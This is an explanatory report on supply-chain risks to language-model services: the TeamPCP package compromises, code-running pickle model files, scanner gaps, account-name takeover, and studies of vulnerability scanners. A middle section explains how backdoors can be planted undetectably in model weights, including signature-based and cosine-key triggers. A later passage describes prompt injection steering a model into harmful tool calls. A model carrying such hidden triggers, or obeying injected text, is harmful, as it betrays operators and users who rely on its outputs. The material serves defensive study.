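| Installed because another package needed it and allowed the latest version | Yes |
| Added without a fixed version to a container built at that time | Yes |
| Installed from an older list of exact versions | No |
| Official LiteLLM Docker image | No |
| LiteLLM's hosted cloud service | No |
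| Installed from the source code on GitHub | No |

The official Docker image, a ready-made container with the gateway in it, was safe because LiteLLM's developers had pinned its dependencies and it did not use the malicious PyPI packages. They had not pinned the scanner, which ran in the same environment as their publishing tokens.

Transitive users were harder to warn because many did not know they had LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. An application's developers can protect their own installations with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency, including transitive ones. But a library's lock file does not protect people who install the library, because their installer uses the version range in the library's published requirements.

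Snyk notes that the malicious versions passed pip's hash checks, but this is true only if the list of hashes was made during the attack. An older list would have blocked the malicious versions.

### From one stolen credential to the next

LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign by a group that calls itself TeamPCP. The monitoring company Datadog traces how the attackers used credentials from one victim to reach others. By 20 March, the day after they took over Trivy, they were spreading malicious code through npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. Their program took stolen npm tokens, identified which packages each token could publish, and automatically released malicious versions of them. The attackers reached tools from Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March, and Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March.

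The best technical evidence linking the Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM attacks is that the malware in all three encrypted stolen data with the same public key. A copycat could have taken this key from the earlier malware, but would have gained nothing by using it, because only the holder of the matching private key could read the data.

Such a campaign keeps growing as long as each malicious package leads to more than one other on average. Suppose the malware in one package runs in N environments, a share s of them holds a token for publishing another package, and the attackers use a share u of these tokens. That package then leads to N × s × u others on average. For example, if the malware runs in 20,000 environments, one in 2,000 holds a publishing token, and the attackers use half of these tokens, they can publish five more malicious packages.

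Withdrawing a package reduces N but does not cancel the tokens already stolen, and their owners do not always cancel them. TechRadar reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys in August 2026 and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

### Estimates of the number of victims

In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files. Its account, InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), says the company linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, using clues such as email addresses and internal server names.

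These clues can point to the wrong company. In one case, a developer's email address belonged to SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contained passwords and keys but nothing to identify their owner, so they are missing from the count. A match also does not show that anyone used the stolen credentials. CyberInsider (2026) therefore treats the 2,488 domains as exposures that researchers attributed to companies, not as confirmed breaches.

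Another company, CloudSEK, reported that the attack affected more than 2,500 companies and about 434,000 build pipelines. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* repeats both figures. The pipeline figure nearly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it is probably a count of files, and one pipeline can produce many files. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock also seem to have used the same data, in which case their similar totals do not confirm each other.

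Many of these victims probably did not lose their data through LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the dates in the records of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085, or 95%, had lost data before the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved the tags of trivy-action, so the Trivy attack is the likely source for most of these organisations. At most 103 of the 2,188 could have first lost data through LiteLLM.

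Hudson Rock advised affected companies to search their logs from 24 March onwards, but such a search could miss a theft through Trivy up to five days earlier. SOCRadar also cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, that attackers used the Trivy stage to get into one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts.

### Using Mistral without installing its package

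On 11 May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the French AI company Mistral's Python package for using its models. TeamPCP was again responsible, according to Dholakia and Jaffer. On Linux machines, the malware ran when a program imported the package, and it stole credentials.

LiteLLM passes requests to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it does not install or import Mistral's package. Instead, it contacts Mistral's service over HTTP using httpx, a general-purpose library.

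LiteLLM still depends on Mistral's service. If the service goes down, requests to it fail, and if attackers control it, they can read the prompts sent to it and return false answers. But they cannot read the gateway's memory or collect its keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, as malicious code inside the process could. So f is close to 1 for the availability of Mistral's models, whether or not the gateway uses the company's package. For the secrecy of other providers' keys, f is close to 1 if the process runs malicious code from Mistral's package and close to 0 if it only exchanges messages with Mistral's service.

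This protection has limits. LiteLLM still runs httpx, which could become malicious, and its developers have to write and maintain the code that communicates with Mistral. The protection also fails if a flaw makes the program receiving the messages run their contents as code. LiteLLM's notice says no user's credentials were at risk, but it also warns users who had installed mistralai separately in the same environment. They could have lost LiteLLM's keys along with their own.

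### Pinning and the delay of security fixes

Pinning helped many people in March 2026, but some pins were too weak. Developers who had pinned trivy-action to a version tag got malicious code when the attackers moved the tag. A commit hash identifies the exact contents of the code, so attackers cannot move it. Pinning to a hash still failed for some users of old versions, because until April 2025 trivy-action called another job, setup-trivy, by its tag. Their copy of trivy-action was safe, but it could then fetch the malicious setup-trivy.

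Pinning a dependency's version also keeps out later fixes. FutureSearch had pinned LiteLLM to the 1.83 series, and its billing stopped because LiteLLM was removing tags that the billing system needed. LiteLLM's developers had fixed this on 12 May 2026, but not in that series. FutureSearch (2026) reports that billing restarted only on 10 June, after an upgrade to 1.86.4. The company also blames itself, because its alerts checked for costs rising too fast but not for costs falling to zero.

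A compromise is to accept new versions, but only after a few days. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The malicious releases in this campaign whose lifetimes are known would not have lasted that long:

| Malicious release | Approximate time available |
|---|---|
| trivy-action | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 10 hours |
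| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2.5 hours |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 3.7 hours |

Even a one-day delay would have kept all of them out. Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy was unaffected partly because the company adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a review.

A three-day wait is often safe enough for security fixes too. LiteLLM had released its fix for the SQL injection flaw by 20 April, and Sysdig recorded the first attack on 26 April. An operator with a three-day delay could have installed the fix by 23 April. But attackers could exploit another flaw within hours of its disclosure, and then three days would be too long.

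PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates, skip the delay for security fixes by default. Limiting this exception to the exact version that contains the fix is safer than accepting the newest release, which could be malicious.

Cooldowns protect users only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. In March, an engineer discovered it after their laptop installed the new version within minutes of its release and began crashing. If all users had waited three days, that crash would not have happened. Security researchers also scan new packages on PyPI, so the delay still gives them time to find malicious code. But they might take longer than three days to notice malware that doesn't cause crashes, and a cooldown would then only postpone the infection.

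## Model files that run code when loaded

Operators who run their own models usually download them from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. A downloaded model is a dependency too. Some file formats let the file's author run code when a library loads the file. The weights, which determine how the model answers, can also make it misbehave on certain inputs even if the file loaded safely.

### How a pickle file runs code

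Python's pickle format, which was behind the ShadowMQ flaws, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can make Python import and call a function. Legitimate files need this ability. To restore a date, for example, Python calls the function that creates dates. But whoever creates the file chooses the function, and some functions can start other programs or delete files. Python calls the function during loading, before the developer's code can inspect the result.

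PyTorch's usual format for saved models, or checkpoints, uses pickle. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a checkpoint is a ZIP archive that stores the weights as plain numbers in separate files. A pickle file in the same archive holds the instructions for assembling them. Malicious instructions in that file run with the full permissions of the process that loads the model, just like code in a malicious package.

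### Storing only numbers

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. It verifies no code, because the format has no place for code that the loader would run. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article published by the computing society ACM, incorrectly describes the format as a way to verify embedded code. The loader could still have a bug, but reviewers have far less to check than with pickle.

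This protection covers only the weights file. A model's repository can also contain Python files, because a new type of model may need code that Hugging Face's transformers library doesn't have yet. Transformers runs these files if the developer turns on the trust_remote_code option. The repository's author can then run any code on the developer's machine, even if the weights are in safetensors.

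### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

Many models still exist only as pickle files, so PyTorch's developers also tried to make pickle safer. In a restricted mode called weights_only, the loader accepts only the functions and data types that ordinary weights need. This mode became the default in PyTorch 2.6.

Developers had used the mode in older versions as a defence against untrusted files, and PyTorch's security page described it as safe. In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that Ji'an Zhou had found a way for a file to run code despite the restrictions. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every version before 2.6.0, so anyone who had relied on the mode in those versions to load untrusted files had been exposed to attack. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

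A second flaw in the mode became public on 27 January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code that way, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), which rates the flaw's severity at 8.8. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0, but fixes can take a long time to reach users. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of its operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which has the fix for the 2025 flaw but not for this one.

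The *B614* rule in Bandit, a tool that checks Python code, recommends restricted loading and safetensors as safe alternatives. PyTorch's developers are more cautious about restricted loading, which is their own feature. Their documentation for *torch.load* still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. They also note that restricted loading doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading the program, and may still allow memory corruption. PyTorch now checks the positions stored in a sparse tensor (one that records only some of its entries) while loading it, but a program that builds its own sparse tensor from loaded numbers must do this check itself.

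The restricted mode also rejects some harmless files, such as those that store a whole model object instead of just its weights. *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, tells users to turn the mode off for these files. The error message says that doing so will probably let the file load but can also let it run code, so users should do it only if they trust the source. A developer in a hurry may turn the mode off without considering the source. Operators can set an environment variable that forces restricted loading throughout a program, including in libraries they cannot easily edit.

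### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also scans models for dangerous files, using the virus scanner ClamAV and results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Protect AI's database held four million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025.

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and looks for suspicious functions. This is harder than restricted loading, which needs only a list of the few functions it allows, because the scanner needs a list of every dangerous function. Python has hundreds of thousands of add-on packages, and a function in any of them might be able to run code. The scanner also has to interpret the file exactly as the loader does, or it may miss instructions that the loader will carry out.

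Researchers continue to find gaps in scanners for malicious model files. Nguyen and colleagues cite three flaws that JFrog found in PickleScan, a popular scanner. They also cite a 2026 paper on malicious files that evade it. *ShadowPickle* (2026) reports that altered pickle files got past several scanners, including Hugging Face's ClamAV. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that a file is safe. Scanners can also flag harmless files, because a file can contain a risky instruction for an innocent reason.

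### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens after a scanner flags a model. They studied the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026, and they call all of them "vulnerable". The database flags models that may run code during loading, models with a hidden architectural change that responds to a trigger, and models that perform unsafe operations while running. The label therefore covers both carelessly made and malicious files.

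The researchers searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face's records of derived models and applications.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Starting points for fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
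| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently mentioned model was a Hugging Face test model, which developers mainly use in automated tests. The most popular model in real use was a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and other developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) to make 24 new models, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

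Fine-tuning does not normally copy malicious pickle instructions into the new model, because the developer loads the old file and then saves a new one. The developer is at risk when loading the old file. Of the 419 derived models, 43 were also flagged. The number of unsafe models may be higher, since most of those derived from the sentiment classifier had never been scanned.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked more closely at 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test code. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported problem. In 533 of these, code could run during loading. The loading function had no safeguard in 272 cases, and in the other 261 the developer had turned the safeguard off or not asked for it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used restricted loading unless the developer turns it off, so some of the 261 may be harmless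 with an up-to-date version. In another 48 places, the program turned on trust_remote_code.

None of the coding patterns the study extracted included a check of the model's hash or origin. But the study kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed developers who do check. It did not run any of the programs, so it could not confirm that anyone loads the models named in them, and its search missed names that a program assembles while running. The results cover only GitHub and Hugging Face and depend on Protect AI's labels being right.

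### When someone else takes over an account name

A program usually requests a Hugging Face model by the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, someone else can register that account name and upload a different model at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested this in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

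A transferred model is more dangerous than a deleted one, because users may notice a deletion when their downloads fail. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working. The old account can then disappear without anyone noticing. If a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops, and programs that still use the old address receive the stranger's files.

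Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the deleted account names and used it to upload a model that opened a connection back to them. They gained access to the machines running the models, though on Vertex AI only to a container with limited rights. A customer of either service could therefore have received a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to models with reusable names.

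Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. But in September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained. Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model to a commit hash. A stranger's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Keeping a private copy also prevents the outage. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the company's software doesn't require it.

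### Triggers hidden in the weights

An operator can load the correct safetensors file and still get a model that its maker has backdoored. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Suppose a bank buys a model to decide on loan applications, and the seller has built it to approve any application with a certain pattern in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank's accuracy tests will almost never include this pattern. Checking a hash or signature won't reveal the backdoor either, because the file is exactly what the seller published.

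*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It gives separate proofs for users who can only send inputs to the model and for users who can also read its weights.

The method can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, from users who can only send it inputs. The attacker adds a part that treats some of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the model's answer. Without the attacker's private key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone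 who reads the weights may notice the added part but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

The result for users who can read the weights is stronger but covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One such network makes its decision from the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(⟨g_m, x⟩ + b_m))

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. Training sets the weights w, while the lists g and the shifts b are random. A dishonest trainer instead chooses each g so that its product with a secret list k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision flips.

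To anyone without k, these lists look like ordinary random numbers. The proof shows that an efficient way to tell the two apart would also solve lattice problems, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on those problems being hard. For a similar network that uses ReLU units instead of cosines, the proof relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

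Anyone who sees an input before and after the cosine backdoor's change can subtract one from the other to get the key, k. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

### How far the proofs reach

These proofs do not show that backdoors in large language models are impossible to find. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof for readable weights needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A trained language model has many layers, and nobody has a formula for how its weights are distributed. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks. Existing tests of the weights failed to stop its backdoor in experiments, but the paper does not fully prove that better tests would fail too.

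*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that such backdoors can be planted in some deep networks. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress its input into far fewer numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models train their first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them.

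The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one that gives almost the same output. This could help a harmful file pass as a harmless one. Even with unlimited computing power, a test for the backdoor can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 0.01 if n is 10,000 times m. This is possible because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them efficiently, but the dishonest trainer has built the network around one.

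Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the cosine backdoor in the 2022 work gives the owner of its key no real advantage over other attackers. The backdoor is hard to detect, but an attacker without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

Defenders have better prospects if the attacker can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who uses only the labels on training examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. This works only if the training procedure can learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many of them can run the same procedure and recover a close copy of the rule.

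Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads a model can do.

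### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but is no longer changed by gradient descent, the usual training method. They also considered a defense that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. A customer could instead demand a mathematical proof that the seller followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone.

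*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, comparing it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. One example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y.

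With n = 100, for example, a user who wants 7 + 5 might randomly pick u = 40. The program computes 7 + 40 = 47 and 5 − 40 = −35, which is 65 modulo 100. It then adds 47 and 65 to get 112, which is 12 modulo 100. If each of the three steps is right 85% of the time independently, the final answer is right at least 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had made the program fail on 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks it to add 7 and 5 directly.

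Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors from some machine-learning models. The methods require no assumptions about the model's inner workings and no access to its weights. But the correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a yes-or-no function that depends on only a few features.

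Nobody has found such a structure in the questions people ask a chatbot. A user can't replace a request for legal advice with several random requests and combine the answers into the right one. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that this approach could one day work for real models.

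## Checking 52 language-model repositories for known vulnerabilities

Nobody has a general way to find a backdoor in a model's weights, but developers have many tools for checking the ordinary software around the model. The most common kind of dependency audit is version matching. A scanner looks up each package's name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities and reports every match, without examining the software's code.

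Mistakes can come from the list of packages, the vulnerability database, or the comparison between them. A correct match can also be irrelevant, because the program may never run the flawed code.

### Vulnerable versions in the models' files

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied version matching to the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. The code imported 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python. The researchers then collected 890 vulnerabilities in these packages from the security company Snyk's database.

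The count of 890 includes flaws in any version of a package, so most models would not have had most of them. Liu and colleagues also checked the files where developers list their dependencies. Of the models with such files, 75.8% had at least one vulnerable version listed.

The paper's overview gives 30 as the number of model repositories with dependency files, but its results section gives 33. The reported share of 75.8% matches the total of 33, of which 25 listed a vulnerable version. If the total were 30, the share would be 83%, so most of these models had the problem either way.

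Of the dependencies pinned to an exact version, 19.8% were vulnerable. The repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, pinned vulnerable versions of both the transformers library and tqdm, the progress-bar library. Of the dependencies with a range of versions, 28.5% were vulnerable, but a range counted as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. For example, the range "4.0 or later" would count as vulnerable if only version 4.1 had a flaw, although pip would normally install a newer version without it.

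Half of the 890 vulnerabilities took more than 56.2 months from introduction to disclosure. Liu and colleagues compare this with a median of 39 months in *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (2023), a study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab of 698 packages. Liu's team suggests that people examine the packages behind language models less closely.

The data only weakly support that explanation. TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework), Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, so the median depends heavily on these three packages. The study also dates each flaw from the release of the earliest version the database lists as affected. If an entry lists every version before the fix, the flaw seems as old as the package, even if a developer introduced it years later.

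Only nine of the 52 models (17.3%) had merged fixes related to vulnerabilities. Those nine had 100 such fixes, 79 of which upgraded a dependency. Half of these upgrades came within 11 days of the repaired version's release, so the projects that dealt with vulnerabilities often did so quickly. The true number of models with fixes may be higher, because the researchers searched for words such as "security" and "CVE" and would have missed upgrades that didn't mention security.

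The developers of the vulnerable packages fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. The remaining 3.1% had no fix.

### What a production system installs

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models' code could reach the flawed functions, nor did they show that any production system used the dependency files they examined. A company can download a model's weights and run them with vLLM, which has its own dependencies, without ever installing the old version of transformers specified in the model's repository. The company may also have vulnerable packages that are not listed in the repository. The 75.8% therefore describes public repositories, created in 2021 on average, and does not estimate how many AI services an attacker could break into.

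A later study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), looked at flaws in software that people use to run language models and build applications with them. The researchers collected 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 that mention language-model components. Of the 133 packages covered by the advisories, they judged that 84, including vLLM and LiteLLM, exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 33 had little to do with language models.

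The most common flaw was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of untrusted data, with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding mistake, so existing vulnerability databases can describe these flaws. However, 30 of the 162 advisories for Python packages had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

They also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, using a list of language-model risks from the security organisation OWASP. An advisory could have several labels. The most common was "supply chain", with 44 advisories. This broad category includes ordinary flaws in tools and libraries, so the label does not mean that a package contained malicious code. Twenty advisories involved giving a model too much power to act, and 12 of these also had the supply chain label. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes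 what the model does, appeared in 18.

These risks often occurred together. In one pattern, an attacker's text leads a model to call a tool with harmful input, and the tool runs that input as a command. The standard advisory fields record the mistake in the tool but not the route through the model, so an operator who receives an alert has to work out whether text from strangers can reach the tool. The study covers only disclosed flaws, so it can't show how many others these packages contain.

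### An invented example of a false alarm and a miss

Suppose a company runs a service that lets users upload a photo and ask a language model about it. The service uses three packages, all invented for this example.

| Package | Database entry | Scanner's result | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image library 2.3 | Flaw in reading TIFF files, fixed in 2.5 | Alert | None, if the service opens only JPEG files |
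| Upload library 1.8 | Flaw in reading uploads, fixed in 1.9 | Alert | Every upload passes through the flawed code |
| Text library 0.9 | None | No alert | An undiscovered flaw that users' questions can trigger |

The scanner has raised one false alarm and missed one of the two real dangers, even though it compared versions correctly. The image library's version is vulnerable, and the database has no entry for the text library.

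Reachability analysis is meant to remove the false alarm. A program builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and searches it for a path from the service's starting points to the flawed function. Here it finds a path to the code that reads uploads but none to the code that reads TIFF files, so it drops the alert about the image library. In the weakest-dependency argument, f is zero for the TIFF flaw if no input can make the service run that code.

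But the service might recognise JPEG files only by their names, while the image library reads a file's first few bytes and picks the matching function from a table. An attacker could then rename a TIFF file photo.jpg, and the library would run the flawed code. If the analysis can't follow calls made through the table, it will have removed an alert about an exploitable vulnerability. The analysis also can't be used on the text library, because nobody has specified which function to look for.

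### How many alerts are false

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, measured false alarms by checking scanners' alerts by hand. They scanned 16 repositories, four each in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, with Trivy and another free scanner, Grype. They confirmed nine of the 113 alerts, and the other 92.0% were false. In the four Python projects, four of the 28 alerts were real.

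The main cause was vulnerable code that the project never used. In one project, ten alerts concerned the Ruby library activesupport, and nearly all described attacks over the web. The project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

Checking whether each project used the flawed functions reduced the number of alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine real ones. The other 33 were false. False alarms take time to investigate, and developers who see too many may start ignoring all alerts.

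The sample is small. A false alert can also become a real one when a developer starts using another part of the library, and a check of the project's own code can miss indirect calls. For example, vLLM's developers could search their code for calls to a flawed Starlette function and find none, even though FastAPI, which vLLM uses, calls that function.

Zhou and colleagues automated the analysis for 12 projects in the Go language and reduced 121 alerts to 31. This worked because Go's vulnerability database lists the flawed functions in a form that programs can read. Advisories for other languages usually mention them only in the description, if at all, so a person has to find them.

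### When "unreachable" code runs

Python call graphs are hard to draw because programs often store a function as a value and call it later. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested the results by running two programs and recording which functions ran. For asciinema, which records terminal sessions, a call graph made with the code-analysis tool Joern had no path to 123 of the 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. For Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

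The researchers wrote most of the scenarios themselves, some of them to reach particular functions in asciinema. But asciinema's own unmodified test script ran 86 of the 123 functions by itself.

A few missing links caused much of the error. The program stores the code for each command, such as "record" or "play", and calls it after reading what the user typed. The graph lacked these calls, so that code and everything it called seemed unreachable. Adding four links connected 50 of the 113 functions.

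The errors also affected security findings. A separate tool had flagged six possible security problems in the two programs. The call graph classified five of them as not reachable, but all five were in functions that ran. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried changing doubtful results from "not reachable" to "unknown", which corrected 62 of the 113 mistakes in asciinema but none of the five that concerned security.

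The error rates are probably not typical. Both programs are small, and the researchers chose them because Joern's graph differed from one drawn by hand. But the test shows that dropping an alert because no path to the function was found is risky, since the analysis may have missed one, whereas a function that runs is certainly reachable. AI agents could be especially difficult to analyse, because the model chooses which tool to call while the program is running.

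### Five scanning tools compared

Scanners can also miss flaws that are already public. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on the same packages and versions. It compared their reports with 1,000 entries from OSV's database, 250 each for Python, JavaScript, Java and .NET packages.

| Tool | Python entries found, out of 250 | All entries found, out of 1,000 |
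|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 237 (95%) | 902 |
| Trivy | 234 (94%) | 961 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 (86%) | 948 |
| OSS Index | 195 (78%) | 614 |
| Dependency-Track | 172 (69%) | 907 |

The best tool depends on the programming language. Dependency-Track found every Java and JavaScript entry but missed almost a third of the Python ones. A tool like this could do very well in a general comparison but still be a poor choice for a typical AI service, which relies heavily on Python.

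The tools also reported many flaws that were not in the reference set. GitHub's database, for example, returned 320 such flaws for the Python packages. Some of these may be real, because the researchers included only some of OSV's entries for each package version, and OSV itself is incomplete. The percentages in the table therefore measure agreement with OSV, and a flaw missing from OSV could not count as a miss.

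Mandl and colleagues repeated the test 13 days later, and Trivy's total rose from 961 to 978. Ten of the additional matches were for Java packages, where the reference entries had not changed, so the improvement came from Trivy's data or matching rules. A company can therefore get a different report two weeks later without changing its software.

### Packages that the scanner doesn't see

All five tools in that test received exact package names and versions. In practice, a scanner often has to work these out itself. Zhou and colleagues tested this on gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning, which lists 15 dependencies in its requirements file. Trivy and Syft, another tool that lists packages, recognised only the five with an exact version. When the researchers made a lock file, both tools found 32 packages, including the transitive dependencies. A scan of all 32 found no known vulnerabilities,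 so a clean report based on only five packages would have happened to be correct, even though it left the rest unchecked.

Differences between scanners can be much larger for container images. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 widely used images. All three scanners reported 2.7% of the distinct findings, while 66.8% came from a single scanner. No scanner reported more than 66.9% of the combined total.

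Part of this disagreement arose because Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images. Most of those failures happened when several copies of Trivy competed for the same cache. The combined total includes false alarms, so the best scanner did not necessarily miss a third of the real flaws. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases, which should find more real flaws but also gives developers more alerts to check.

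Python packages can include compiled libraries written in languages such as C, and a scanner that looks up only the package's name may miss flaws in those libraries. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) found vulnerable libraries inside 39 packages, which together have more than 47 million downloads a month. Version matching can also miss code that developers have copied from another project.

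These bundled libraries can cause false alarms too. Linux distributors often add a security fix to an older version of a library instead of moving to the new version. A scanner that relies only on the original project's version numbers will then report a flaw that the distributor has already fixed.

### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

A perfect scanner with a complete database would still miss flaws that nobody has disclosed. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many there might be. If flaws enter a system's software at a steady rate of λ per year, and each stays unknown for T years on average, the expected number of unknown flaws at any moment is

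N = λ × T

Suppose two flaws enter each year and each stays unknown for exactly 4.7 years. The flaws still unknown today are those that entered during the last 4.7 years, so there are 2 × 4.7 = 9.4, or about nine. The answer is the same if the time to discovery varies, as long as it averages 4.7 years. This is an example of Little's law.

The rate of two a year is only an illustration. The 4.7-year figure from Liu and colleagues is a median, but the formula needs a mean. Some flaws in their data stayed hidden for more than a decade, so the mean is probably higher. The data also leave out flaws that nobody has disclosed yet, which may include the hardest to find. On the other hand, the study may have dated some flaws too early. Using the 39 months from the broader Python study instead would lower the estimate to 6.5.

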